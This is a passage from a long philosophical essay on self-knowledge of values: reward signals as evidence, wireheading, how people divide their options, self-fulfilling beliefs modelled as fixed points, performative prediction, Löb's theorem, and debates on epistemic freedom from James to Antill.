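One commenter objected that the comparison does not justify this. When a camera films a real apple, there is a fact about whether half the apple has turned blue, but when the apple exists only on the screen, the blue half could be a fault or part of the picture. The commenter's example was someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill. We could say the illness is disturbing her rewards, or that she values singing only when healthy. Two people could agree about every signal she ever receives and still disagree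 about which description is right. The commenter thought people often disagree about values in this way, for instance over whether they would enter a machine that gave them perfect but illusory experiences.

The reply compared values with the temperature of a gas. In the standard model, temperature determines how widely the particles' speeds vary. Someone who knew every particle's velocity could estimate the temperature very precisely but would still be slightly unsure of it, and there would be nothing else in the gas to measure. Temperature is still useful. By analogy, two people with similar rewards could estimate their values differently because they started with different assumptions, presumably built into their bodies.

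This shows that a quantity can be meaningful even if no amount of data would determine it exactly. But the uncertainty about the gas is tiny, while the two sides of the experience machine argument want entirely different lives. If reward signals can't settle a difference that large, a person can still be wrong about many of her values, but some of the questions she cares about most may have no correct answer.

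Johannes, another commenter, described a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but doesn't want to hurt people, and so avoids it. Does he value hurting people or not hurting them? The authors suggested that he could explain the pleasure away, as the diner did with her disgust. Once he knows that he has a built-in sadistic response, the pleasure is weaker evidence that he values causing pain. That inference is sensible if the built-in response and his values are separate causes. A less scrupulous sadist would say that the response *is* one of his values, and it is not obvious what evidence would prove him wrong.

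People may also have motives for dismissing certain signals. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* pointed out that some drug users happily say they love the drug, while others say it is hacking their brains. According to the commenter, these users differ in how they feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Someone who finds this thought unpleasant, perhaps because of what other people would think, will come to regard the craving as an intrusion. She believes she has seen through the drug to what she truly wants, but this belief comes from her dislike of being a drug user.

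The commenter's other example was an allergy pill that makes someone increasingly drowsy. Eventually she stops fighting the tiredness, gives up on her work and her New Year's resolution, and goes to bed because she wants to. The pill is still working, but she now treats its effect as her own wish.

An author replied that this was mostly compatible with the account. A person's picture of the world includes herself, and imagining herself taking the drug produces its own rewards. She can therefore assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who takes it. This explains the conflict, but she can't tell from it which of the two rewards is faulty.

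The same freedom could protect a self-description from the evidence. Once the woman has decided she is a teacher at heart, she can blame a dull session on lack of sleep. If she had decided instead that she was only avoiding her flat, she could have attributed an enjoyable session to relief at being out of it.

### Someone who rewrites her own rewards

Wentworth and Lorell intended their account partly to explain why people do not all want to wirehead, which means taking control of one's own reward signal and turning it up. If reward is evidence about what is valuable, tampering with it is like forging a bank statement to become rich. They credit Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt with an earlier, idealised version of this idea, called value reinforcement learning.

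But a person might have to tamper with her rewards. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagined someone whose brain loses all its reward signals, so that she no longer feels excitement, disgust or anything else. She has a device that lets her program rewards back in. With some effort, she could roughly recreate her old excitement at solving problems and her disgust at the thought of eating bugs, or she could invent completely new reactions. What should she do, and how could her rewards be evidence of anything once she had written them herself? Learning about her values from them would be like learning about the squirgle from a video she had made.

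The commenter herself thought her life would not become pointless. Her values might survive the loss of her rewards, as Harry Potter could survive the loss of all the books.

An author replied that anyone who foresaw this should arrange for something to push her later self to restore the old rewards. There would be some push anyway, because people make most everyday plans using stored estimates of what is valuable, and these would outlast the rewards for a while. Her friends would also want her to have fairly normal reactions again. By contrast, a mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no reason to choose one set over another.

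The commenter agreed that she would probably restore her rewards, but thought this was a problem for the account, because her values would then be determining her rewards, when her rewards were supposed to determine the facts about her values. People do something similar in ordinary life when they try to make the things they value more rewarding. If she can have values without any reward signals, someone who fully understood her reward system would still not know everything about her values.

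The author disagreed, and compared her to a small messaging app that stores its users' messages in a database and keeps copies in a cache, which is faster but less stable. Suppose something wipes the database and the owner refills it from the cache. Engineers would still call the database the source of truth, because this was an unusual event. In the same way, the author said, a person's values normally rest on her reward signals, even if on one occasion she could use her stored beliefs about her values to restore those signals.

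This is a good answer if the stored copy is accurate. If a cache garbles a message, the sender may remember what she wrote, but nobody can check the stored belief of the woman with the device in this way. Suppose that before the loss her rewards mostly tracked approval, but the belief she stored was that she valued teaching. She programs herself to enjoy her trainees' progress and to feel nothing when people praise her. A love of teaching will then compress her rewards very well, and her self-description will be true. Only a surviving record of her old rewards could show that she had changed her values while trying to restore them.

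The reply also depends on such cases being rare. Nobody has the device, but people do choose jobs, friends and routines partly in the hope of learning to enjoy them, and what they already believe they value often guides those choices. If this is common, stored beliefs regularly rewrite parts of the database, and the comparison gives much less reason to treat rewards as decisive.

### Values outside the reward record

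In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Aronowitz (2024) draws on reinforcement learning to argue that even a complete and reliable record of rewards would leave out the state space, her term for how the world is divided into situations and actions. Someone has to make this division before a learning system can compare its options. In a board game the rules largely supply it, but a person planning her Saturday can ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay in or go out. She may end up with a different Saturday depending on which question she asks.

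Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are those of a secular person. But she still divides her days at sunset, and when she plans lunch, she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old religious life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options.

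One could reply that a state space merely reflects values that lie in the rewards. Aronowitz grants that this would be true of some artificial systems. She imagines a designer building three machines for the same hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out, and one to clear the paths. The designer fixes each machine's rewards first and then gives it the most useful map, taking into account the resources needed to use it. The trimmer's map shows the height of the hedges, and the path-clearer's shows the weight of obstacles. An observer could often guess a machine's job from its map, but the map would add nothing to what the machine values.

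People do not get their maps this way. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Language, culture and old memories all shape how people divide the world, and their current rewards do not determine how they do it.

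This is good evidence that state spaces have sources of their own, but it doesn't show that dividing the world in a certain way is a form of caring. French speakers presumably don't care more than Germans do about people turning corners. Aronowitz also says she found no attempt to test whether people's past values persist in how they now divide the world, so the case of Masha rests on more general findings about memory. If Masha would happily eat a cheeseburger, she may have kept a habit and lost the value.

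Aronowitz argues for the further step by claiming that caring about something partly consists in attending to the distinctions that matter to it. Her example is Hamza, who always picks whichever of the options he considers is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane and chooses double-pane because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he does not think to sort by it. If he regularly does this sort of thing, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. On the view that values are located only in rewards, he cares about birds fully but plans badly, so he ought to change how he sorts windows. Aronowitz thinks he could also become consistent by caring less about birds.

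She then reverses the example. Zaid has no interest in birds, but he spends a lot of time making plans with his brother, who knows all about them, and he picks up his brother's way of dividing the world. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though not necessarily a decisive one. She admits she is not sure whether this verdict is intuitive.

Wentworth and Lorell could perhaps treat Masha's question about meat and dairy as an out-of-date entry in the cache, left over from rewards she no longer gets. This would not work for Zaid, because his way of sorting the world came from his brother and was never a copy of any rewards of his own. If Aronowitz is right that that way of sorting is part of what he values, Zaid could describe his rewards perfectly and still be wrong about his values.

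Aronowitz's view suggests another way an inquiry can change values. When the woman asks whether she stays late for the teaching, the approval or the company, she may start sorting her evenings by those three reasons for the first time. On that view, this new way of sorting them could already be a small change in what she values, even before she reaches an answer or feels differently about the work.

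## When does a belief about one's values make itself true?

Once the woman believes that she values teaching, she acts on the belief, and afterwards she may care about teaching more than before, less, or just as much. Let x be her estimate of how strongly she values teaching, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as strongly as she could value anything, and let f(x) be how strongly she values it after responding to that estimate. A fixed point is any x for which f(x) = x, which means her estimate stays accurate.

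The function is only an illustration. Nobody has measured one for a real person, and a single number may be a poor summary of how much someone cares about teaching. The function also leaves out how much she valued teaching before she had any belief about whether she did, so it cannot show whether her inquiry strengthened a value or created one.

If f(x) = 0.4 whatever she believes, her inquiry can reveal what she values but not change it, much as measuring a table doesn't change its length. If f(x) = x, every belief makes itself true. She would be right whether she decided that she loves teaching or that she doesn't care about it, though whether she would be justified is a separate question.

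Most people are presumably somewhere in between. Suppose she is too, and that after each response she looks again, correctly sees how much she now values teaching, and takes that as her new belief. Her beliefs are then x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on.

### Four ways of responding

Suppose that when she believes she values teaching at x, she actually comes to value it at f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. She would value teaching a little whatever she believed, but the more of a teacher she thinks she is, the more trainees she takes on and the more she comes to care. In her initial enthusiasm she puts x at 0.8. After a few months she finds that she values teaching at only 0.6, so she lowers her belief to 0.6 and gives up one of the trainees. The next two times she checks, she finds 0.5 and then 0.45. Her belief gets half as far from 0.4 each time and settles there, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If she had begun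 by believing that she did not value teaching at all, her belief would have risen through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 towards 0.4.

Half of the 0.4 depends on her belief, even though these readings look much like repeated measurements of a table. She would value teaching at only 0.2 if she somehow became convinced that she didn't care about it. But her first guess fails Biggs's test, because she would have ended up valuing teaching just as much if she had started from a different guess.

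Her first guess matters far more if f is the S-shaped curve f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. When her belief is weak, she does almost nothing about it and the value fades, but when it is strong, she arranges her life around teaching. If she starts at 0.55, her belief rises to 0.575, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.98. If she starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.425, 0.39, 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02. A colleague's passing remark that she would make a good teacher could account for the difference between the two starting points. A belief of exactly 0.5 would also be accurate, but the slightest deviation from it would grow.

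The slope of f explains why she returns to some fixed points and leaves others. Where the slope is between −1 and 1, a small error in one belief leads to a smaller error in the next, so the fixed point is stable. Where the slope is steeper, the error grows. The S-shaped curve is flat at 0 and 1, but its slope at 0.5 is 1.5, so an error of 0.05 grows to about 0.075.

Merton's bank could have a curve like this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, which readers consider when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The paper's response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. By the slope rule, only 0.1 and 0.9 are stable. The AI could honestly publish any of the three, because each would be accurate once readers had seen it.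 The depositors would prefer 0.1, but accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to choose it.

In the third case, f(x) = 1 − x, and believing that one holds the value weakens it. This resembles the case of the woman who was embarrassed to think she stayed late to win admiration. If she believes she values admiration at 0.8, her embarrassment lowers the true figure to 0.2. She notices this, relaxes, and goes back to enjoying compliments, so the figure returns to 0.8. Her beliefs alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for as long as she keeps checking.

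A belief of 0.5 would be accurate, but she never reaches it by replacing each belief with her latest finding. If she instead moved halfway from her old belief of 0.8 to the 0.2 she found, she would land on 0.5 immediately. Her beliefs would also approach 0.5 if her embarrassment were milder. With f(x) = 0.75 − 0.5x, for example, they would go 0.8, 0.35, 0.575, 0.4625 and so on, alternating above and below 0.5.

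Finally, her response might jump. If she rates the strength of her love of admiration below 0.5, she indulges it without a thought, and its true strength is 1. If she rates it at 0.5 or more, she is so ashamed that she stops caring about admiration altogether, and its true strength is 0. No belief she could hold about its strength would be accurate. Yet at every moment she cares about admiration to a definite degree, and a friend who kept his opinion to himself could get it right.

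*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses a similar case, a sentence that amounts to "you assign this statement a probability of less than 30 per cent", which is false if you give it 30 per cent and true if you give it 29. One proposed repair lets the reasoner be very slightly unsure of her own probabilities. She can then think there is a 30 per cent chance that her probability for the sentence is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly above, which makes 30 per cent the right answer. The woman could likewise be unsure which side of 0.5 she was on. This would make her uncertainty reasonable, but she would still care about admiration either completely or not at all.

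### Published predictions

Economists met this problem in forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it was about. Two 1954 papers replied to this sort of pessimism. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon's paper considered elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

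Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from a public one, to which people can respond. In their model, suppliers use a published prediction P of the price to decide how much to produce, which leads to an actual price R(P). They asked whether the forecaster can publish a price that will still be right after everyone has responded, so that R(P) = P. They and Simon showed that such a prediction exists if the price (or, in Simon's case, the vote) stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

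The same argument applies to the woman. Her belief x runs along the bottom of a square and her value f(x) runs up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. Her curve starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends at the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner invite the reader to connect the two ends with a pencil. If the pencil stays inside the square and never leaves the paper, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the belief at that point is accurate.

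This is the intermediate value theorem applied to f(x) − x. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also applies to several quantities at once, such as a person's beliefs about how much she values teaching, company and approval.

The curve for the woman's love of admiration jumps from above the diagonal to below it, which an upward jump could not do. If she resigned from her job and trained as a teacher as soon as x reached 0.5, her curve might jump from 0.1 to 0.9, but beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 could both be accurate. In general, if her response is never self-defeating, meaning that believing more strongly never makes her care less, she has at least one fixed point, and so at least one accurate belief, however many jumps there are.

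Later critics attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel among writers who thought that continuous reactions misrepresent how people behave in society and concluded that the 1954 result rarely applies. A forecast can also fail in more ways in an economy than on a single curve. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

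Proving that an accurate prediction exists is also much easier than finding one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe her. The woman needs less knowledge if f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, since looking repeatedly will bring her to 0.4. If f(x) = 1 − x, she has to recognise that her estimates keep alternating between the same two values.

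Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group of trackers, a public prediction can come true if everyone fully believes it, even where no correct private prediction was possible. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe her. A woman with the S-shaped response could have the same difficulty convincing herself. If she recites "I value teaching" every morning without believing it, x may still be 0.3.

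The woman's position is also unusual because she can't keep her prediction private in the way an economist can, by withholding a forecast from the people whose response could affect it. Even if she never tells her colleagues what she has concluded, she knows it herself, and hers is the response that matters.

### Stable and optimal predictions

The same problem arose in machine learning when companies began to act on their models' predictions. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. The usual remedy is to collect new data and refit the model, but the refitted model changes the data again.

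"Performative Prediction" distinguishes performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A model is stable if it is the best available model for the data that people produce in response to it. Refitting it to those data would return the same model, so stability is a kind of fixed point. A model is optimal if it has the smallest error when every model is judged on the data that people would produce in response to that model.

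Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics could describe the woman's evenings. Before each one, she forecasts how likely she is to enjoy it. If she gives teaching an even chance, she enjoys it 70 per cent of the time, and each 10 points she adds to the forecast make her 2 points more likely to enjoy it. If she gives polishing slides an even chance, she enjoys it 30 per cent of the time, and each 10 points she takes off the forecast make her 2 points less likely to enjoy it.

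Her stable forecast for a teaching evening is 75 per cent, and when she makes it, she enjoys exactly 75 per cent of these evenings. Her optimal forecast is about 83 per cent, although she then enjoys only about 77 per cent of them. The average squared error is 0.1875 for the stable forecast and about 0.1833 for the optimal one. Exaggerating makes her evenings a little more predictable, which reduces her error by more than the exaggeration adds. In general, if μ is the coin's built-in lean and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence, the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) above an even chance and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) above it. Here both μ and ε are 0.2.

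Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error learning and steering. A person who judged her self-knowledge only by the size of her errors would have a reason to steer. Experts paid under a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty face the same temptation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

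In the four cases above, by contrast, the woman's value was an exact number, so any fixed point had no error and was therefore optimal. The jump has no fixed point, but it does have an optimal prediction, 0.5, which is off by 0.5, while every other prediction is off by more. Perdomo and colleagues use the same function to show that an optimal prediction can exist where no stable one does.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who is willing to randomise can do better than this, whether or not the response is continuous. At the jump, she could switch at random between 0.5 and a number just below it. The outcome would then be 0 about half the time and 1 the other half, so her average forecast would match the average outcome. This would be useful to someone who publishes thousands of forecasts, but it would not help the woman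 much, because whichever belief she held tonight would still be wrong by about half.

### When refitting settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Each refit shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If the woman is estimating one number and judges her estimates by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires only that the absolute value of f's slope stay below some limit less than 1.

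The response f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x meets this condition, since its slope is 0.5 everywhere. The response f(x) = 1 − x just fails it, and goes back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that dropping any one of their assumptions allows cases in which refitting never settles. But beliefs can still settle when the condition isn't met. The S-shaped curve is too steep in the middle to meet it, and the woman's beliefs settle wherever she starts, though they are no longer guaranteed to settle in the same place.

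*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even when the condition holds, refitting reaches the stable point only in the infinite limit, so in practice people stop when the updates become small enough. The woman will never quite reach 0.4 either, but nobody could tell a love of teaching at 0.401 from one at 0.4.

A more serious problem is that the basic theory assumes deploying the same model always produces the same data. A person who has spent a year with trainees may no longer respond to "I value teaching" as she did on the first evening, because she has since heard their bad excuses and seen one of them pass an exam. If each round changes the curve as well as her place on it, we can't infer much about where she will end up from convergence on a fixed curve.

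A stable belief may also be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data people produce in response to such a model never count against it. The woman can check fairly easily that her self-description fits her life now, but she would find it much harder to learn how well another would have fitted the life it led to, since she hasn't lived that life.

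Perdomo (2025) proves that predictions can match outcomes in this way and still explain none of the variation in them. The S-shaped curve is an example if f(x) is the chance that she will choose teaching on a given day. A forecast of 0.5 makes the chance exactly 0.5, so it is accurate but doesn't help her predict her choice. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would also be accurate, and she could use either to predict what she will do. Refitting would at least tend to move her away from 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a worse case, in which the only stable model has the largest error of any model, even under conditions that make refitting converge to it.

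### Löb's theorem

So far the woman has discovered how she responds by looking. A very logical person might try to work out from her armchair that a self-fulfilling belief is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, seems to describe someone who does this. It concerns formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic. In words, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable" and an arrow for "if … then":

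□(□P → P) → □P

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) follows the logician Raymond Smullyan in reading □P as "the reasoner believes P". Löb's theorem then applies to any reasoner who meets four conditions. She can consider sentences that refer to her own belief in them. If she believes both A and "if A, then B", she believes B. If she believes something, she believes that she believes it. She believes everything her logic proves.

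Suppose someone believes that if she believed she valued teaching, she would value it. She considers a sentence S, which reads "if I believe S, then I value teaching". If she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it, so she would conclude that she valued teaching. By her starting assumption, that conclusion would be true. She has therefore shown that if she believes S, she values teaching. This is S itself, so she believes S. Since she can see that she believes it, she concludes that she values teaching.

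LessWrong's entry on hyperstitions writes "P is a hyperstition" as □P → P and claims that reasoners who satisfy Löb's theorem "believe all personal hyperstitions". As stated, this is false of any reasoner who doesn't believe everything, because in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the woman does not believe that she values juggling. Then "if I believe I value juggling, I value juggling" counts as true, so "I value juggling" is a hyperstition by the entry's formula. If she believed all her hyperstitions, she would believe that she values juggling, which contradicts the supposition.

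The theorem requires the reasoner to *believe* that the belief would make itself true. It therefore doesn't apply to a patient whose pain would ease if she trusted a pill but who has never heard of placebos. *Open technical problem*, which looks for a more intuitive proof of the theorem, includes this requirement when it states the theorem informally: someone who believes that believing a prophecy would make it come true will believe the prophecy. The corrected claim is that these reasoners believe every hyperstition that they believe to be one.

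This is still an odd way to reason about one's values. Suppose the woman knows that she has the S-shaped response, and so knows that she would value teaching if she fully believed that she did, and would not if she fully believed that she didn't. Löb's theorem applies to both statements, so she ends up believing both that she values teaching and that she doesn't. A sensible person in her position would conclude that she could end up either valuing teaching or not, and would want to know which way she was already leaning.

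The trouble extends beyond hyperstitions. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logic of belief breaks down when it covers reasoners who can consider sentences like S. That logic assumes that a reasoner never believes a contradiction, but adding Löb's theorem implies that she does. Ahrenbach responds by weakening the axioms. Real people already fall well short of the standard ones, since they overlook many of their own beliefs and most of what those beliefs imply. The usual version of Löb's theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited amounts of both.

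Even a perfect reasoner of this kind could be wrong about her values, because the theorem proves only that she *believes* P. In arithmetic we trust what a system proves because we think its axioms are true. Here the crucial premise is a claim about how she responds to her own beliefs, namely that believing she values teaching would make her value it. If the premise is true, her belief will come true because of that response, and would have done so even if she had got the belief from a horoscope. If she would in fact value teaching at 0.4 whatever she believed, the same flawless reasoning will still convince her that she loves it, and she will go on valuing it at 0.4.

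## What should one believe when believing makes it so?

Suppose that whatever the woman believes about whether she values teaching becomes true at once, and that she knows this but hasn't yet made up her mind. The eleven late evenings can't help her decide, because whether she values teaching now depends on what she is about to believe. She will be right whatever she concludes, which gives her no reason to conclude one thing rather than the other.

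Philosophers often discuss this puzzle with an example from Mark Johnston. An eccentric millionaire credibly offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You would like the money. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, asks whether you would also have any reason to think the belief true.

### James and the runner

William James defended some self-fulfilling beliefs in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe". He was answering W. K. Clifford, who thought it immoral to believe anything without sufficient evidence. In Clifford's example, retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith*, a shipowner believes without good evidence that his ship is seaworthy. It sinks with everyone aboard, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for their deaths.

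James replied that some facts can't come about unless someone first believes that they will. He thought it absurd to forbid faith for lack of evidence where "faith in a fact can help create the fact". Helms, in *On What We Should Believe*, gives the example of a runner who will win her race if and only if she believes she will, because confidence makes her faster. Clifford's rule forbids the belief, since nothing yet guarantees that she will win, so she loses if she obeys it.

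This doesn't excuse the shipowner, because his confidence didn't make the ship any more seaworthy. It also gives little support to the religious belief that James most wanted to defend, since God's existence presumably doesn't depend on anyone's faith.

The runner must also know how her confidence affects her. A vain runner who has never thought about it might believe she will win simply because she wants to, and she would be right too. If a belief were acceptable whenever holding it made it true, her wishful thinking would be acceptable. A gloomy runner who believes she will lose will also be right, so accuracy can't be what makes the cheerful belief better.

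### Velleman's epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman accepts that either belief would be permissible. His "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) distinguishes two ways the future might be open, a distinction Holton explains for students in *Free Will XV*. The future is metaphysically open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world allow more than one outcome. It is epistemically open if there is more than one thing that a person could correctly say will happen. Even if physics has settled that the woman will take on trainees, she might have been right to say that she wouldn't, because believing it would have stopped her. Velleman thinks this helps to explain why people feel free when they decide. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* favors a simpler explanation, that people feel free partly because they can't tell from their evidence how they will decide.

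Velleman applies the idea to actions because he thinks an intention is a self-fulfilling belief. To intend to take on two trainees in January is to believe that one will do so because of that very belief. The belief leads to action because people want to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to act as they expect to. Velleman also requires that the person want the belief to come true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* illustrates this condition with an insomniac who lies awake because he is sure he won't sleep, but who doesn't intend to lie awake.

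Velleman argues that rules about evidence exist to help people reach true beliefs. A rule against keeping a belief without evidence serves that purpose, but he sees no point in forbidding someone to form a belief that would be true if she formed it. She would be "running toward the evidence", because her belief would supply it. When either of two beliefs would be true if she formed it, she can choose between them by asking which outcome she wants.

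Bernard Williams argued that nobody can knowingly believe something at will, because she would see that she had no reason to think it true. Velleman replies with Barbara Winters's point that a wish can start a belief without having to sustain it. If someone pays you to believe that pigs can fly, you will still have no evidence for it afterwards. But if the millionaire pays you to believe that you will be a millionaire, you have excellent evidence as soon as you believe it.

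### Evidence that arrives too late

Paul Grice thought that evidence had to come before belief. If his going to London depended on his accepting that he would go, he could have satisfactory evidence that he would go only after accepting it. Other people could use that evidence, but he could not use it to reach the belief.

Grice's argument seems to support disbelief. You will become a millionaire only if you believe you will, and you don't yet believe it, so your current evidence suggests that you won't.

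Antill rejects this conclusion because he thinks it treats deliberation as a function that takes in a fixed set of beliefs and returns a verdict. But here the verdict is one of the relevant facts. If the woman tries to take it into account, her reasoning becomes circular. Whether she values teaching depends on whether she believes she does. As Gareth Evans observed, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, so she is back to asking whether she values teaching.

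She might notice after an hour that she still has no view, and conclude that she doesn't value it. Antill replies that her indecision so far doesn't show what she will conclude now. He also doesn't think she can properly suspend judgment, because she would first have to weigh the evidence and find it insufficient, and she never finishes weighing it. On his account, the evidence supports no attitude.

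### Can the same evidence permit two answers?

According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence permits only one attitude to any given proposition. Matthew Kopec and Thomas Raleigh have used self-fulfilling beliefs to argue against it. If the woman may believe either that she values teaching or that she doesn't, her evidence permits two attitudes to the same proposition.

Antill's *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) points out how radical Velleman's view is. Critics of uniqueness often have in mind two people who weigh the same evidence by different but equally reasonable standards. Velleman would allow the same person, using the same standards in the same circumstances, to either believe or disbelieve something.

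Antill thinks Velleman has confused acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. The two usually go together, but in this case the woman knows that she will acquire a true belief whatever she concludes, and she still doesn't know whether she values teaching. A thirsty person can reasonably choose either lemonade or iced tea, because both can be equally good. But "I value teaching" and "I don't" can't both be true, so Antill concludes that any reason sufficient to establish one must rule out the other.

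He doesn't think her preferences can break the tie either. If helping at the Red Cross and at a soup kitchen are equally good morally, she can choose the Red Cross because she wants to learn first aid, which is another reason for *doing* it, but her wish to be a teacher isn't another reason to think that she is one.

Antill's objection is weaker against Raleigh, who is willing to judge beliefs by how accurate they would turn out to be. But a defender of uniqueness can also reply that once the woman believes she values teaching, her evidence includes that belief and supports only that answer. If she had believed the opposite, her evidence would have been different. She never has evidence that supports both answers. This reply preserves uniqueness as a rule about the beliefs she already holds, but it doesn't tell her which belief to adopt.

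### Bob and the chasm

Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) is about what people should believe if their aim is accuracy. In one of her cases, Bob is preparing to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree x that he will succeed, his chance of success is x.

Any degree of confidence would therefore match his chance of success, but only some would minimise his expected squared error. He succeeds with probability x, when his squared error is (1 − x)², and fails with probability 1 − x, when it is x². His expected error is therefore

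x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This comes to 0.25 if his confidence is 0.5, 0.09 if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 0 or 1. By this rule, Bob should be certain either that he will cross or that he will fall, and it makes no difference which.

Greaves compares evidential and causal versions of such rules. Under an evidential rule, any correlation between a belief and the facts matters, while under a causal rule, only the belief's influence on the facts does. Both give the same result for Bob, because his confidence affects his jump. They could give different results for the woman if a teacher she admired as a child had given her both her love of teaching and a tendency to believe she has it. Believing it tonight would then be evidence that she values teaching but would not cause her to value it.

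Rules that reward accuracy can also favour plainly false beliefs. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance of coming out, so her best forecast for each is 0.5 and her expected squared errors add up to 2.5. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. She can predict this correctly, so her only error is 1, for the child in front of her.

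Such trades are called "epistemic bribes". *Counterfactualism* argues against the norm of believing what is in fact true, and tries to answer the objection that its own norm would permit these bribes. One could also judge each belief only by its own accuracy, so that Emily couldn't offset one error against ten successes. Antill accepts that this narrower rule avoids some of the bad results, but he is puzzled about why someone who cares about having true beliefs would adopt it.

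### Deciding what will be true

Antill's own answer is that the woman can decide the matter. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it. You expect to lose in both cases, but you reach that expectation differently. Antill thinks someone who knows her belief is self-fulfilling can reach it as she would reach a decision, by asking which outcome would be best.

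Antill separates reasons that show something good about *having* a belief from reasons that show something good about *what* one believes. Suppose the woman's colleagues like people who think of themselves as teachers. Their approval is a benefit of having the belief, and Antill doesn't count it as a reason to think the belief true. If valuing teaching would make her life better, that is something good about what she would believe, which he calls an optimistic reason. He thinks such a reason can properly support a belief when the believer controls whether the belief is true. By this standard, Bob should believe that he will cross.

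This seems right for Bob, who already wants to reach the other side. It is harder to apply when the question is what to value, because the woman has to use her existing values to judge which answer would be best. If she cares about being useful, she has a reason to become someone who values teaching. If she cares mostly about approval, she may decide it is best to keep caring about it. Antill's method can help her choose one value using her others, but if believing could settle all her values at once, she would have no values left to judge by.

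### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Helms describes a game with the opposite problem. A player wins $1,000 if and only if she doesn't believe that she will win. Believing she will win therefore makes her lose, and believing she will lose makes her win. If she is agnostic, she also wins, and because she knows the rules, she has excellent evidence that she will.

Imagine a sign that lights up whenever a competitor is winning. She sees it lit and infers that she will win, but the sign goes dark as she forms the belief. Helms concludes that either no attitude is appropriate here, or there is a fourth attitude besides belief, disbelief and agnosticism.

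He also discusses earlier work by Reaber, who thought that genuine dilemmas of this kind might arise only for highly idealised reasoners. Reaber's everyday example is Laila, who dislikes cockiness and can easily read your face. If you believe she will agree to a date with you, she won't.

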